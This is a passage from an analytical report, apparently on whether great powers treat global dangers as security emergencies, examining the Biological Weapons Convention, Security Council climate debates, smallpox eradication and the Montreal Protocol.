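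Nixon chose the fourth option. Kissinger relayed his orders on 25 November in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce all biological warfare, plan the disposal of its stocks and support the aims of the British draft. Its scientists could still study offensive aspects of germs where defense required it. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxin weapons as well.

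In public, Nixon warned that biological weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. He said mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying more bluntly in private that the United States would never use germs, so they were no good as a deterrent, and "if somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em". The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this. Nixon thought it would give "our house liberals something to think about", according to notes that Wampler quotes.

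### What the treaty prohibits and what it leaves out

For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, Moscow insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together. In March 1971 it presented a draft on biological weapons alone, and that August the superpowers submitted identical texts. Historians have little direct evidence of why the Soviet leaders changed their minds. Détente had made agreements with Washington more attractive, and the talks on gas were making no progress. The new text also left out investigations by the Secretary-General, so Moscow could sign without having to admit inspectors.

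The treaty came into force in March 1975. China, one of Sears's three great powers, did not join until 1984.

| Subject | What members promise | What the treaty leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins without a peaceful justification, or equipment for using them in war | A list of agents, permitted amounts, or an explicit limit on research |
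| Existing stocks | To destroy them or convert them to peaceful use within nine months | Anyone to confirm it |
| Transfers | Not to pass such weapons to anybody or help anybody make them | Common rules for exporting equipment that also has peaceful uses |
| Suspected cheating | To consult one another and to cooperate if the UN Security Council investigates a complaint | An inspectorate, or any way around a permanent member's veto |
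| Use in war | To keep their obligations under the Geneva Protocol | An explicit ban on use, though members agreed in 1996 that the treaty covers it |

The gap in verification exists partly because a laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and a weapons program could use the same culture. Whether growing it violates the ban depends on what the scientists intend to do with it, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the culture.

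### A danger to mankind, or a weapon nobody needed?

On one reading, Nixon and the other leaders accepted that biological weapons endangered humanity. Nixon's public statements support this reading, as does his August 1972 message to the Senate. Byron (2012), in *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*, quotes him as saying that the treaty would increase the security of both "the United States and the world community".

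The other reading is that the United States gave up a weapon it did not need and had an interest in denying to others. Meselson argued that a country with nuclear weapons had nothing to gain from developing a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, since weaker countries could copy it. The council's staff also described biological agents as relatively inexpensive and thought almost any industrial nation could produce them, but they did not draw Meselson's conclusion in their summary.

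Much of the evidence about the ban fits both concern for humanity and national interest. A disease that might spread back to the attacker's own country is a danger to everyone and also a poor weapon. On the day Nixon renounced biological weapons, he kept a chemical arsenal of roughly 30,000 tons, which his advisers thought might deter a Soviet chemical attack. That choice fits national interest, but chemical weapons cannot start an epidemic, so someone concerned only for humanity could have made it too.

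Toxins are a better test because they do not spread from person to person and so threaten humanity no more than gas does, yet Nixon gave them up too. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, but the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, which incapacitated people without killing them, was worth further research. This favors the national-interest reading. The staff summary also favors it, because it makes no argument about human survival, but this is weaker evidence, since officials writing for a security council would naturally discuss security. Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, which would be odd if they believed they had helped to save humanity.

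Low usefulness would also explain why the United States could accept a treaty without inspectors. In the earlier invented example of two racing states, a state would gain nothing by building a useless weapon alone and lose nothing if only its rival built one. Building it would still make a catastrophe more likely, with an expected loss of 50 whatever the rival does. A government that sees the weapon this way should hold back even if it is certain the rival will cheat. Nixon renounced biological weapons more than two years before the treaty, without a Soviet promise in return. A government that thinks the weapon might be useful may have a reason to build it, and the lack of inspectors makes cheating easier.

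### Why so few countries have wanted them

Research on other countries mostly supports the explanation that biological weapons have little military use. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organized biological weapons programs since 1900. Most programs employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use. Cross and Carus conclude that limited military usefulness explains this record better than a moral taboo does, and that governments willingly outlaw weapons they consider nearly useless.

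Studies of proliferation also contradict the idea that biological weapons are a poor country's nuclear bomb. They do not find that governments seeking nuclear weapons rely on biological ones in the meantime. But this does not refute the second reading of Nixon's decision, because American officials may have acted on a fear that turned out to be exaggerated.

The rare use of biological weapons does not prove that they are useless. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet nine governments value theirs as deterrents. Cross and Carus reply that biological weapons cannot deter in the same way, because a government would have to announce that it had them, which the nearly universal ban makes untenable. But if so, the ban is one of the reasons the weapons have so little use. Their better evidence is that the norm against them has arguably weakened in recent years, yet the number of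 programs has not increased.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around 1973, soon after signing the treaty, its leaders greatly expanded the work and hid much of it in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. Cross and Carus estimate that the whole program employed tens of thousands of people, and they believe it developed effective munitions. Soviet scientists worked on smallpox and plague, which can pass from person to person. The main agents in the American arsenal, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not spread easily this way, so the Soviet program was probably a greater danger to humanity than the American program Nixon had closed.

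This is a problem for the low-utility explanation as well as for the treaty, because the Soviet Union spent heavily on a weapon that was supposed to be nearly useless. Cross and Carus note that little is known about any Soviet doctrine for using germs, and that the military may not have had one for the battlefield. They attribute the program to internal politics, bureaucratic pressure and fear of enemies. In several other countries, they find, influential scientists persuaded governments to start programs and looked for a military purpose afterwards.

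Suspicion of the United States probably contributed to the expansion of the Soviet biological weapons program. A retired American general claimed in 1964 that spreading the bacteria that cause brucellosis over the Soviet Union could stop an attack on Western Europe. The CIA also secretly kept 100 grams of anthrax, along with smallpox and other agents, after Nixon ordered the stocks destroyed. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. These revelations may have helped sustain the program, but the CIA's stock became public only in 1975, after the expansion had begun.

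In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson at first found this plausible, but he later led a team that studied the outbreak there. In 1994 the team showed in *Science* that the spores had spread through the air. It identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip stretching about four kilometers south, downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died up to 50 kilometers away. The team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped, although others have suggested much more.

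The United States asked Moscow for an explanation in 1980 but had no right to inspect the laboratory. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak and that the Soviet Union had continued its biological weapons program. American intelligence had badly underestimated the program. Cross and Carus recall that a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called this the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

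### The search for verification

In 1995 members of the Convention began negotiating a protocol to check compliance. The final draft would have required governments to declare their defensive programs and certain laboratories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed. American officials doubted that the protocol could detect cheating, and they feared that it would expose defensive research and companies' trade secrets.

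The Bush administration was right that the protocol would have been imperfect. If less than a gram of anthrax could kill dozens of people, no inspector could account for every dangerous quantity. Cross and Carus agree that small programs look almost the same as civilian research, but say large military ones are more likely to leave signs, such as special units and training exercises. Inspections might therefore have exposed a program like Biopreparat even if they missed a small group of scientists, so the protocol's flaws were not a sufficient reason to end the negotiations.

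Without a protocol, a formal complaint still goes to the Security Council. Russia was the first to use this procedure, in 2022, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted for it, three members voted against and ten abstained. The request got little support because most governments did not believe the accusation, but even a guilty permanent member could have vetoed the investigation.

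Members set up a new working group in 2022 to strengthen the treaty. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes its ninth and second-to-last session, held in August 2026. Delegates made progress on a body to review scientific developments, including how often it would report. They remained divided over transfers. Some wanted easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others wanted to keep the right to refuse exports. Compliance and verification were also on the agenda. The group had five days left to negotiate and finish its report for the 2027 review conference.

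### A qualified success

There is only weak evidence that the great powers accepted that biological weapons endangered humanity. Nixon said he did, but his officials' papers mostly concern the weapons' usefulness and political drawbacks. The Soviet leaders signed the treaty and then expanded their work on contagious diseases as weapons, which suggests that they did not accept the danger to humanity at all. China stayed out of the treaty for its first nine years.

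The measures were more impressive. The United States destroyed its biological arsenal, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and governments outlawed the possession of biological weapons, where earlier law had only banned their use. Governments rarely give up a whole arsenal, even when they expect to lose little by it. But the treaty did not require members to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program after joining.

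Cross and Carus find that the number of offensive biological weapons programs peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the treaty came into force. The number is much lower now. In 2025 the American government said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs and that it had concerns about Iran and China. The treaty probably deserves some credit for the decline, because it gave Western governments a legal basis for confronting Moscow after Soviet scientists defected, and because governments now go to great lengths to hide such work. Changes of government and loss of interest ended other programs.

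"Qualified success" is therefore a fair description. The treaty established a nearly universal prohibition and survived a massive violation. But for its first two decades it did not make humanity secure from the most dangerous biological weapons program in existence, so by Sears's standard it would have looked like a failure in 1985.

Cross and Carus see little prospect of a biological arms race today. They doubt that advances in biology or artificial intelligence alone will change this, because making a military weapon still takes a sophisticated organization and physical testing. They also note that campaigns to present engineered pandemics as an existential threat have largely failed to bring emergency measures, which they take as further evidence that large deliberate releases are improbable. That inference is unconvincing, since governments can ignore a correct warning. If the ban survives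 mainly because biological weapons are of little use, it will be in most danger when a government believes it can control where a disease spreads or protect its own people from it.

The case suggests that rivals may agree to ban other technologies only when they judge them to be of little use as weapons, though one treaty cannot establish that as a rule. It also shows that this judgment can be influenced by argument. Meselson told Kissinger that biological weapons were very dangerous and that the United States did not need them, and the council's staff relied on the second argument when it recommended giving them up.

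## Whether the Security Council can make climate change a security matter

Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force when it finds a threat to peace. Since 2007, governments have repeatedly asked it to take up climate change. Its debates show what happens when governments present a danger to the planet to a body that could, in principle, declare an emergency.

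### From the first debate to the 2011 statement

Britain called the Security Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007, and more than fifty delegations spoke. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007), the British Foreign Secretary, Margaret Beckett, said climate change was about "our collective security" and not "narrow national security". The small island states spoke of their own survival. The Maldives' delegate recalled his president's warning some twenty years earlier that a two-meter rise in sea level would virtually submerge the country. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change was as dangerous to them as guns and bombs were to large nations.

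Many developing countries objected to the Council holding the debate. Pakistan spoke for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that includes most of the UN's members, and accused the Council of encroaching on the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. China said that climate change was essentially a development issue, and that the Council lacked the expertise and broad membership to deal with it. The American delegate mostly described his country's spending on clean technology, and said that good government was the best way to make states secure.

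Germany called a second debate in July 2011. The United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011) reports that President Marcus Stephen of Nauru said climate change was as great a threat as nuclear proliferation or terrorism. He asked the Council to formally recognize it as a threat to peace, appoint a special representative, and assess whether the UN could cope with the consequences. Russia replied that the danger to peace was hypothetical and that a regular review would only politicize the issue. In a speech published by the Group of 77 (2011), the speaker asked whether anyone could seriously want to meet migration with a "militarized response".

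For much of the day the Council could not agree on anything. The American ambassador, Susan Rice, said that by staying silent it was telling countries whose existence was in danger "Tough luck", and called this "pathetic" (Center for Climate and Security, 2011). By evening the members had agreed on a statement that the possible effects of climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" to peace. They also asked the Secretary-General to mention such effects in his reports where they contributed to a conflict. Weinlich (2011) observed that the speakers were almost more interested in whether the Council was the right place for the debate than in the danger.

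### The draft resolution of December 2021

The Council held four more open debates on climate change between 2018 and 2021, according to the IIEA's *Climate and Security at the UN Security Council*. It also began to mention climate risks in resolutions on particular places, such as Somalia, Mali and the Lake Chad basin. Germany drafted a general resolution in 2020 but never brought it to a vote. Ireland and Niger then wrote a narrower one.

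The draft resolution, published by the UN Security Council (2021), was mostly about information and planning. The Secretary-General would have had two years to report on how climate change affected security in places already on the Council's agenda. He would also have made climate risk central to the UN's work on preventing conflict. Peacekeeping missions would have considered climate risk in their assessments, and their staff would have received training within existing budgets. The draft recognized the Paris Agreement and the 1992 UN climate convention, under which governments negotiate emission cuts, as the main forums for climate policy. It contained no sanctions or emission limits. The draft never invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, although the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* says that the Council was acting under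 it.

On 13 December twelve members voted for the draft, India voted against it, China abstained, and Russia vetoed it. The sponsors pointed out that 113 countries had put their names to the text, and Russia answered that 80 had not. Crisis Group called the draft "relatively modest". According to a commentary published by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, the draft's main purpose was symbolic, to give climate change a permanent place on the Council's agenda as an earlier resolution had done for women, peace and security.

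### Why three large states objected

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the draft distracted from the deeper causes of conflict. He also accused Western states of using the climate to escape responsibility for their own actions, according to the official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2021). In *Russia blocks UN resolution on climate change fearing unwarranted western intervention* (2021), the Indian critic Goswami called "securitise" an ominous term with unclear implications.

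India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, argued that the sponsors wanted to move climate decisions from a forum where all states negotiate by consensus to one where a few states could decide for the rest. Several of those states had done much to cause the problem. He said rich countries should provide a trillion dollars in climate finance, and that talk of security hid their failure to keep earlier promises.

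China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, used the scholars' term when he urged the Council to avoid "securitization of climate issues". He said that droughts, food shortages and unfair distribution of resources led to conflict more directly than climate change did. He also complained that the draft left out the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country must act but rich ones must do more. He suggested that the Council could make itself useful by monitoring whether developed countries were keeping their commitments.

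India's point about representation is sound, and Kenya, which voted for the draft, partly shared it. Its ambassador noted that some of the resolution's strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier, and he called on the Council to have the courage to deal with the major emitters as well. But India also had an interest in keeping the talks under the climate convention, where the consensus rule lets it block a decision. At Glasgow it had helped to weaken a promise to end coal power. On the Council it had a temporary seat and no veto.

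The objection that climate change belonged in another forum was weaker, since the draft left negotiations over emissions in their existing forum. Niger's representative asked why the Council had been able to adopt resolutions on COVID-19 even though the World Health Organization already existed. None of the three opponents answered him in the speeches after the vote.

### What "threat multiplier" leaves out

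Supporters of Council action usually call climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it makes existing dangers worse. A group of retired American generals and admirals popularized the phrase in a report published the day before the 2007 debate, and Beckett used it in her speech. The phrase helped in the Council because it connected climate change to war, which is within the Council's mandate.

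Suppose one country has a 10 percent chance of civil war over the next ten years and another has a 0.1 percent chance. If drought raises each by a fifth, the first country's chance becomes 12 percent and the second's 0.12 percent. Nearly all the added danger is in the first country, so it makes sense to send mediators and grain there. But the sea can make an island uninhabitable even if there is no conflict for climate change to worsen. Nauru's appeal was about that kind of loss, which the phrase "threat multiplier" does not cover.

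The term "threat multiplier" also leaves out the cause of climate change. It directs attention to herders and farmers in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, rather than to the power stations and cars that warm the planet. The remedies it suggests, such as early warning and mediation, would be much the same if the warming were natural.

The evidence for the multiplier is real but modest. In a 2019 *Nature* paper by Katharine Mach and colleagues, eleven experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3 and 20 percent of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and judged that poverty and weak government mattered much more. Russia was therefore wrong to dismiss the link, but China had some reason to say that other causes were more direct.

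What speakers wanted to protect, and what they asked for, varied a good deal:

| Speaker or text | What needs protecting | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2007 | The collective security of an interdependent world | Governments reach a shared understanding of the danger |
| Pacific island states, 2011 | The survival of their countries | The Council recognizes a threat to peace and appoints a special representative |
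| Vetoed draft, 2021 | Mainly fragile countries and the UN missions in them | Reports, training and better analysis |
| Britain, 2026 | The nation, as well as the world | Governments put climate into threat assessments and contingency plans |

Speakers still described climate change as a threat to all humanity. In 2021 the American ambassador called the climate crisis a threat to "every person in every nation". But the practical proposals mostly concerned stability, borders and the work of soldiers. As early as 2007, the British had asked delegates to discuss migration and border disputes.

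### From the veto to late 2026

After the veto, supporters concentrated on the Council's existing work. A debate in June 2023 dealt largely with how extreme weather hindered peace operations, as the United Nations' *With Climate Crisis Generating Growing Threats to Global Peace* shows. By January 2026, 11 UN missions included climate change in their work, according to the Planetary Security Initiative (2026), though the subject still had no formal mandate of its own.

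American policy had changed again by November 2025. The United Nations' *Highlighting Rapidly Growing Links between Climate and Conflict, Security Council Emphasizes Need* reports that the American delegate said that month that the UN should go "back to basics". He defended President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement by pointing to a permanent member, evidently China, that produced more than 26 percent of the world's emissions. Russia repeated its old objections, while China accepted discussion of climate in particular conflicts. Kyed and Chambers (2026) say in *Climate, Peace and Security in the UN Security Council* that geopolitical divisions, funding cuts and the American withdrawal are straining this work.

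In September 2026 the General Assembly pledged to help countries threatened by rising seas (Gearino 2026, *Climate Crisis Is No Longer a ‘Distant Warning,’ UN Leader Says*). Britain meanwhile turned to the national security argument that Beckett had avoided. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *What climate security means now* (2026), Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband called climate change and the loss of nature "an urgent national security issue" and said it should concern "the generals, not just the green campaigners". At the COP31 climate conference that November, he introduced a Special Representative for Climate Security who had chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. He admitted he saw the security argument partly as a way to "build an even wider coalition for climate action" (Miliband 2026, *Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31*).

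### Has anyone securitized the climate?

Olaf Corry argued in 2012 that climate change lacks the features that securitization needs. It has no enemy to defeat, because it results from ordinary activities such as heating a house. It builds up over decades, so there is no moment of attack, and no victory would end the emergency. He concluded that politicians may use the language of security, but their policies mostly treat climate change as a risk to be managed. The 2021 draft supports his conclusion, since it repeatedly refers to "climate-related security risk" and proposes reports and training instead of emergency action.

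Other scholars think this sets too high a standard for securitization. Maria Julia Trombetta argued in 2008 that environmental dangers were changing what security meant, by adding prevention and cooperation to it. Franziskus von Lucke and his colleagues distinguish arguments about the planet, states' territory and individual people, and accept that some may succeed while others fail. They found that such arguments had influenced policy in the United States, Germany and Mexico but had little effect in Turkey.

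Uchaev and Kvartalnov, however, hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize climate change has failed. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If success only requires a policy made to address a threat, as Thierry Balzacq holds, then the climate work of 11 missions is a small success. But that work helps people live with the effects of warming and does nothing to reduce emissions. The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 384 parts per million in 2007 to about 427 in 2025. The Council took no extraordinary action to protect humanity's survival.

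### Emergency declarations

Since 2016 more than 2,000 jurisdictions, most of them local, have declared a climate emergency. The declarations rarely gave officials new powers, and it is hard to find a national policy that one of them clearly caused. Britain's government was already considering a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050 when the House of Commons declared an emergency on 1 May 2019. The government had asked its advisers about such a target in October 2018, they published their recommendation the day after the declaration, and the country adopted the target in June. Canada's House of Commons declared an emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of a major oil pipeline.

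In the United States, declaring an emergency can give the president additional powers. President Joe Biden resisted calls to use them for the climate. In January 2025, President Donald Trump declared a national energy emergency to increase the supply of oil, gas and other fuels, and the Interior Department used it to shorten some environmental reviews to at most 28 days. A declaration can evidently change policy quickly when the law attaches powers to it and the government wants to use them.

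### Rivalry or the nature of the problem?

Rivalry helps explain Russia's veto. Russia distrusted what Western governments might do with a new mandate, and its relations with them were very bad by December 2021. But it had raised similar objections in 2007 and 2011, when relations were better. India and China took similar positions to each other, although their soldiers had fought a deadly border clash eighteen months before. Both believed that rich countries should pay for most of the damage and should not decide the matter among themselves.

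Rivalry explains American policy even less well. American delegates treated the issue with little urgency in 2007, called the Council's silence pathetic in 2011, spoke of a security crisis in 2021, and in 2025 wanted the Council to leave the subject alone. Russia, still a rival, wanted the same. The changes in American policy followed changes of president, which fits Nathan Sears's view that leaders' beliefs matter.

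The nature of the problem better explains why so little depended on the vote. If Russia had abstained, the UN would have gained a report and some training, and emissions would have continued as before. An order to cut emissions would have had to bind China, the United States and Russia, which are among the largest emitters and have vetoes. It would also have had to change what nearly every factory and household does, and sanctions and troops are poorly suited to that. Even the Pacific islands said in 2007 that they did not expect the Council to join the negotiations over emissions. They may have asked for little because they expected a veto, and their early drafts might show whether they had wanted more.

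## Whether global threats can be handled without securitization

Governments eradicated smallpox and phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Security Council did not declare a threat to peace in either case. Sears counted ozone among the partial successes of macrosecuritization and left smallpox off his list. Both cases show what governments can achieve against a global danger through ordinary politics, and what makes that possible.

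### The Soviet proposal

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught its most common form, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century. By the 1950s vaccination had largely ended it in Europe and North America. In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's members. The Assembly had rejected the idea as unrealistic three years earlier.

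Zhdanov argued for eradicating smallpox on practical grounds. The Soviet Union had stopped the disease at home in 1936, but infected travelers kept bringing it back from Afghanistan and Iran. Fenner, Henderson and colleagues (1988), in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the official history, reproduce the resolution that followed. It called smallpox a "permanent threat", but its main argument was that controlling the disease was costing the world more than eradication would. It did not mention a point of no return or request emergency powers.

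WHO's members voted unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox but provided almost no money. WHO estimated that vaccinating everyone in the infected areas would cost about $98 million, and it planned to spend $191,000 on smallpox in 1960. The United States preferred its own campaign against malaria and said nothing in the debate.

By 1965 the malaria campaign was failing and the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poorer countries. President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would help to end smallpox by 1975. According to *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela 2010), his advisers saw this as a fairly cheap and uncontroversial way to show a commitment to international cooperation. At home, one official defended such health programs by calling disease and poverty the best breeding place for communism. Some Americans did therefore treat disease control as a security matter,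 but the threat they named was Soviet communism, and the United States would soon need Soviet vaccine for the smallpox campaign.

### Finding the outbreaks

WHO's intensified smallpox program began in January 1967, when 10 to 15 million people were catching the disease each year and 1.5 to 2 million were dying of it. WHO had originally planned to vaccinate 80 percent of the population in every infected country. If each patient would infect five people where nobody is immune, immunizing four of those five leaves one new case for each old one, and the outbreak stops growing. In general, when each patient would infect *R* people, the share that must be immune is 1 − 1/*R*. But people who miss vaccination often live near each other, so smallpox could survive in a country that had met the target.

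Health workers in West Africa found that they could make faster progress by concentrating on outbreaks. The method, called surveillance and containment or ring vaccination, worked as follows:

1. Searchers went from house to house with a picture of the rash and asked who had seen it. Some programs paid a reward for reporting a case.
2. They isolated the patient, usually at home. In India they sometimes paid beggar families to stay in one place.
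3. They vaccinated the household and everyone who had met the patient, then the surrounding houses. Vaccination within about three days of exposure usually prevented the disease.
4. They watched these contacts for about two weeks and drew a new ring around anyone who fell ill.
5. They traced where the patient had caught the disease, which often led to an outbreak that nobody had reported.

If this reduces the number of people each patient infects from five to one half on average, 100 cases lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of about 100 more cases. The outbreak dies out even if most of the country remains unvaccinated.

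The method suited smallpox unusually well. In *Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, Fenner and his colleagues note that the rash was easy to recognize, people without symptoms did not spread the virus, and no animal carried it. The vaccine could survive heat, and a two-pronged needle made it easy to give. Seventeen of the 21 countries in the West and Central African program were free of smallpox within two years.

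Smallpox took longer to eliminate in Asia. Refugees carried it back into Bangladesh after the 1971 war, and tens of thousands of health workers had to search the region before transmission stopped there in 1975. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who developed the rash on 26 October 1977 and survived. Independent scientists then inspected the countries where the disease might remain, at least two years after each country's last known case. In May 1980, the World Health Assembly accepted that smallpox had been eradicated.

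### Why the superpowers worked together

Foreign donors and international organizations spent $98 million on the program between 1967 and 1979, and the infected countries spent about $200 million. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* lists contributions of $25 million from the United States and $8.8 million from the Soviet Union. These figures understate the Soviet share, because the accounts valued vaccine at about $17 per thousand doses when it cost $30 to $40 to make in industrialized countries. Between 1958 and 1979 the Soviet Union gave other countries more than 1.4 billion doses directly, which would have been worth $42 million to $56 million at production cost.

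Smallpox eradication was a bargain for everyone. The disease had been costing the world more than $1.35 billion a year, while the campaign cost an average of $23 million a year. In 1968, the United States spent $150 million protecting itself from smallpox, six times its total contribution to the campaign. Had deaths continued at the 1967 rate, smallpox would have killed 70 to 90 million more people between 1980 and 2026. The number of deaths averted is probably lower, since ordinary vaccination would have continued to spread.

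CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* attributes the superpowers' cooperation to WHO's help, each side's own interest in the result, and health experts being able to work together. Manela adds that the leaders paid the program little attention once they had approved it. When some Soviet vaccine was poor, Donald Henderson, the American who ran the program, settled the matter quietly with Soviet officials. WHO could also take the credit that neither superpower would have given the other. All of this would have been harder if presidents had declared an emergency.

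A drawback of working without an emergency was that the smallpox program was always short of money. In February 1976, with smallpox apparently confined to Ethiopia, Henderson warned that he could not pay for the work there beyond April or May.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then reacts in two steps:

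Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can go on to destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful, but disputed that such evidence existed. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Producers resisted further limits. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut CFCs.

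Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted such a hole. In September 1986 the main American industry group accepted the idea of international limits. Its members expected new American rules and wanted foreign competitors to face the same ones. DuPont also knew that it could make substitutes, but that nobody would buy them while CFCs were cheaper. It still opposed a complete phase-out until March 1988, when a scientific panel reported ozone losses over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

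Governments had by then signed the Montreal Protocol, on 16 September 1987, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole.

| Part of the treaty | How it works | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled cuts | Rich countries had to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999; poorer countries got ten extra years | Giving firms time and a reason to develop substitutes |
| Trade limits | Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty | Making it unattractive to stay out and sell to everyone else |
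| The fund, added in 1990 | Rich countries pay the extra costs that poorer ones face in switching | Bringing in China and India, which had stayed out |
| Adjustment | Members can speed up cuts in chemicals already covered, by a two-thirds vote if necessary, without ratifying a new treaty | Keeping up with the science |

The power to adjust the Montreal Protocol's limits probably mattered most, because halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer. In 1990 members agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

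Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and governments have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. The Protocol's scientific panel projected in 2022 that, if countries keep to the treaty, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. CFCs also trap heat, and *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path to Recovery* (Andersen, Rockström and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing them delayed dangerous tipping points in the climate.

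### Alarm or bargaining?

Some evidence supports Sears's classification. Scientists presented ozone loss as a danger to life everywhere. Participants at a conference in Toronto in June 1988 said that humanity's experiment with the atmosphere could have consequences "second only to a global nuclear war". But this warning came nine months after the Protocol, so at most it helped to strengthen the agreement.

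The treaty itself reads more like riskification. In its preamble, the members promise "precautionary measures" and say they will take technical and economic considerations into account. When President Reagan ratified it in April 1988, he called it a monumental achievement and praised the negotiations between business and environmental groups. *Ozone Diplomacy, Ozone Regime Negotiations, and the Arctic* (Özçelik, 2021) also treats the case as a successful environmental negotiation.

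American officials also had a strong economic argument. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had cut its CFCs, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. On these figures, unlike the two racing states in the earlier example, the United States could benefit from acting without trusting other countries to do the same.

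By the first test, the great powers accepted that ozone loss was a serious danger to health, but there is little sign that they thought it threatened human survival. Nobody claimed this about smallpox, which people had lived with for thousands of years.

The second test, whether governments took extraordinary measures, is harder to apply to ozone. They took the unusual steps of abolishing a whole family of useful chemicals and letting other countries vote to tighten their obligations, but they did so through ordinary regulation, trade law and foreign aid. Sears's label therefore fits if "extraordinary" means ambitious, but poorly if it means breaking the normal rules.

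The smallpox campaign did break such rules in places. Manela describes a team in India that entered a tribal leader's home at night and vaccinated him by force after a violent struggle. This was not typical, but it shows that people can lose ordinary protections without anyone declaring an emergency for humanity.

Both cases pass the third test, since smallpox is gone and the ozone layer is recovering. Alarm about the ozone hole put pressure on negotiators and may have brought the treaty forward by years, but the agreement depended more on substitutes, money and trade.

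### Why ordinary cooperation was enough

Smallpox and ozone had several features in common that nuclear weapons lack:

| | Smallpox | Ozone | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap remedy | A vaccine at about 10 cents a person | Affordable substitutes for most uses | Dismantling is affordable, but governments fear losing their protection |
| Few powerful losers | Almost nobody gained from the disease | A few chemical firms, which could sell the substitutes | The most powerful states |
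| Visible progress | Anyone could recognize a case | Instruments in many countries measure the gases | Inspectors can count missiles, but a state might hide warheads |
| Military advantage at stake | None in letting the disease spread | None | It is the reason for having them |

Two successes cannot show that these features were necessary, but we can compare them with similar efforts that lacked one. The malaria campaign had more American money than the smallpox program and the same organization behind it. It failed largely because mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, its cheap remedy. Visibility also matters. Polio paralyzes fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infects, so it can spread widely before anyone notices. Governments resolved in 1988 to eradicate polio by 2000 and missed the target.

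The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, ran into trouble when the businesses it affected had more to lose. The United States had supported it when the affected firms had other products to sell. But according to E-International Relations, the Protocol almost stalled over methyl bromide, a highly toxic pesticide. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate substitute, and the United States obtained exemptions for 2005 that covered more than a third of its earlier use.

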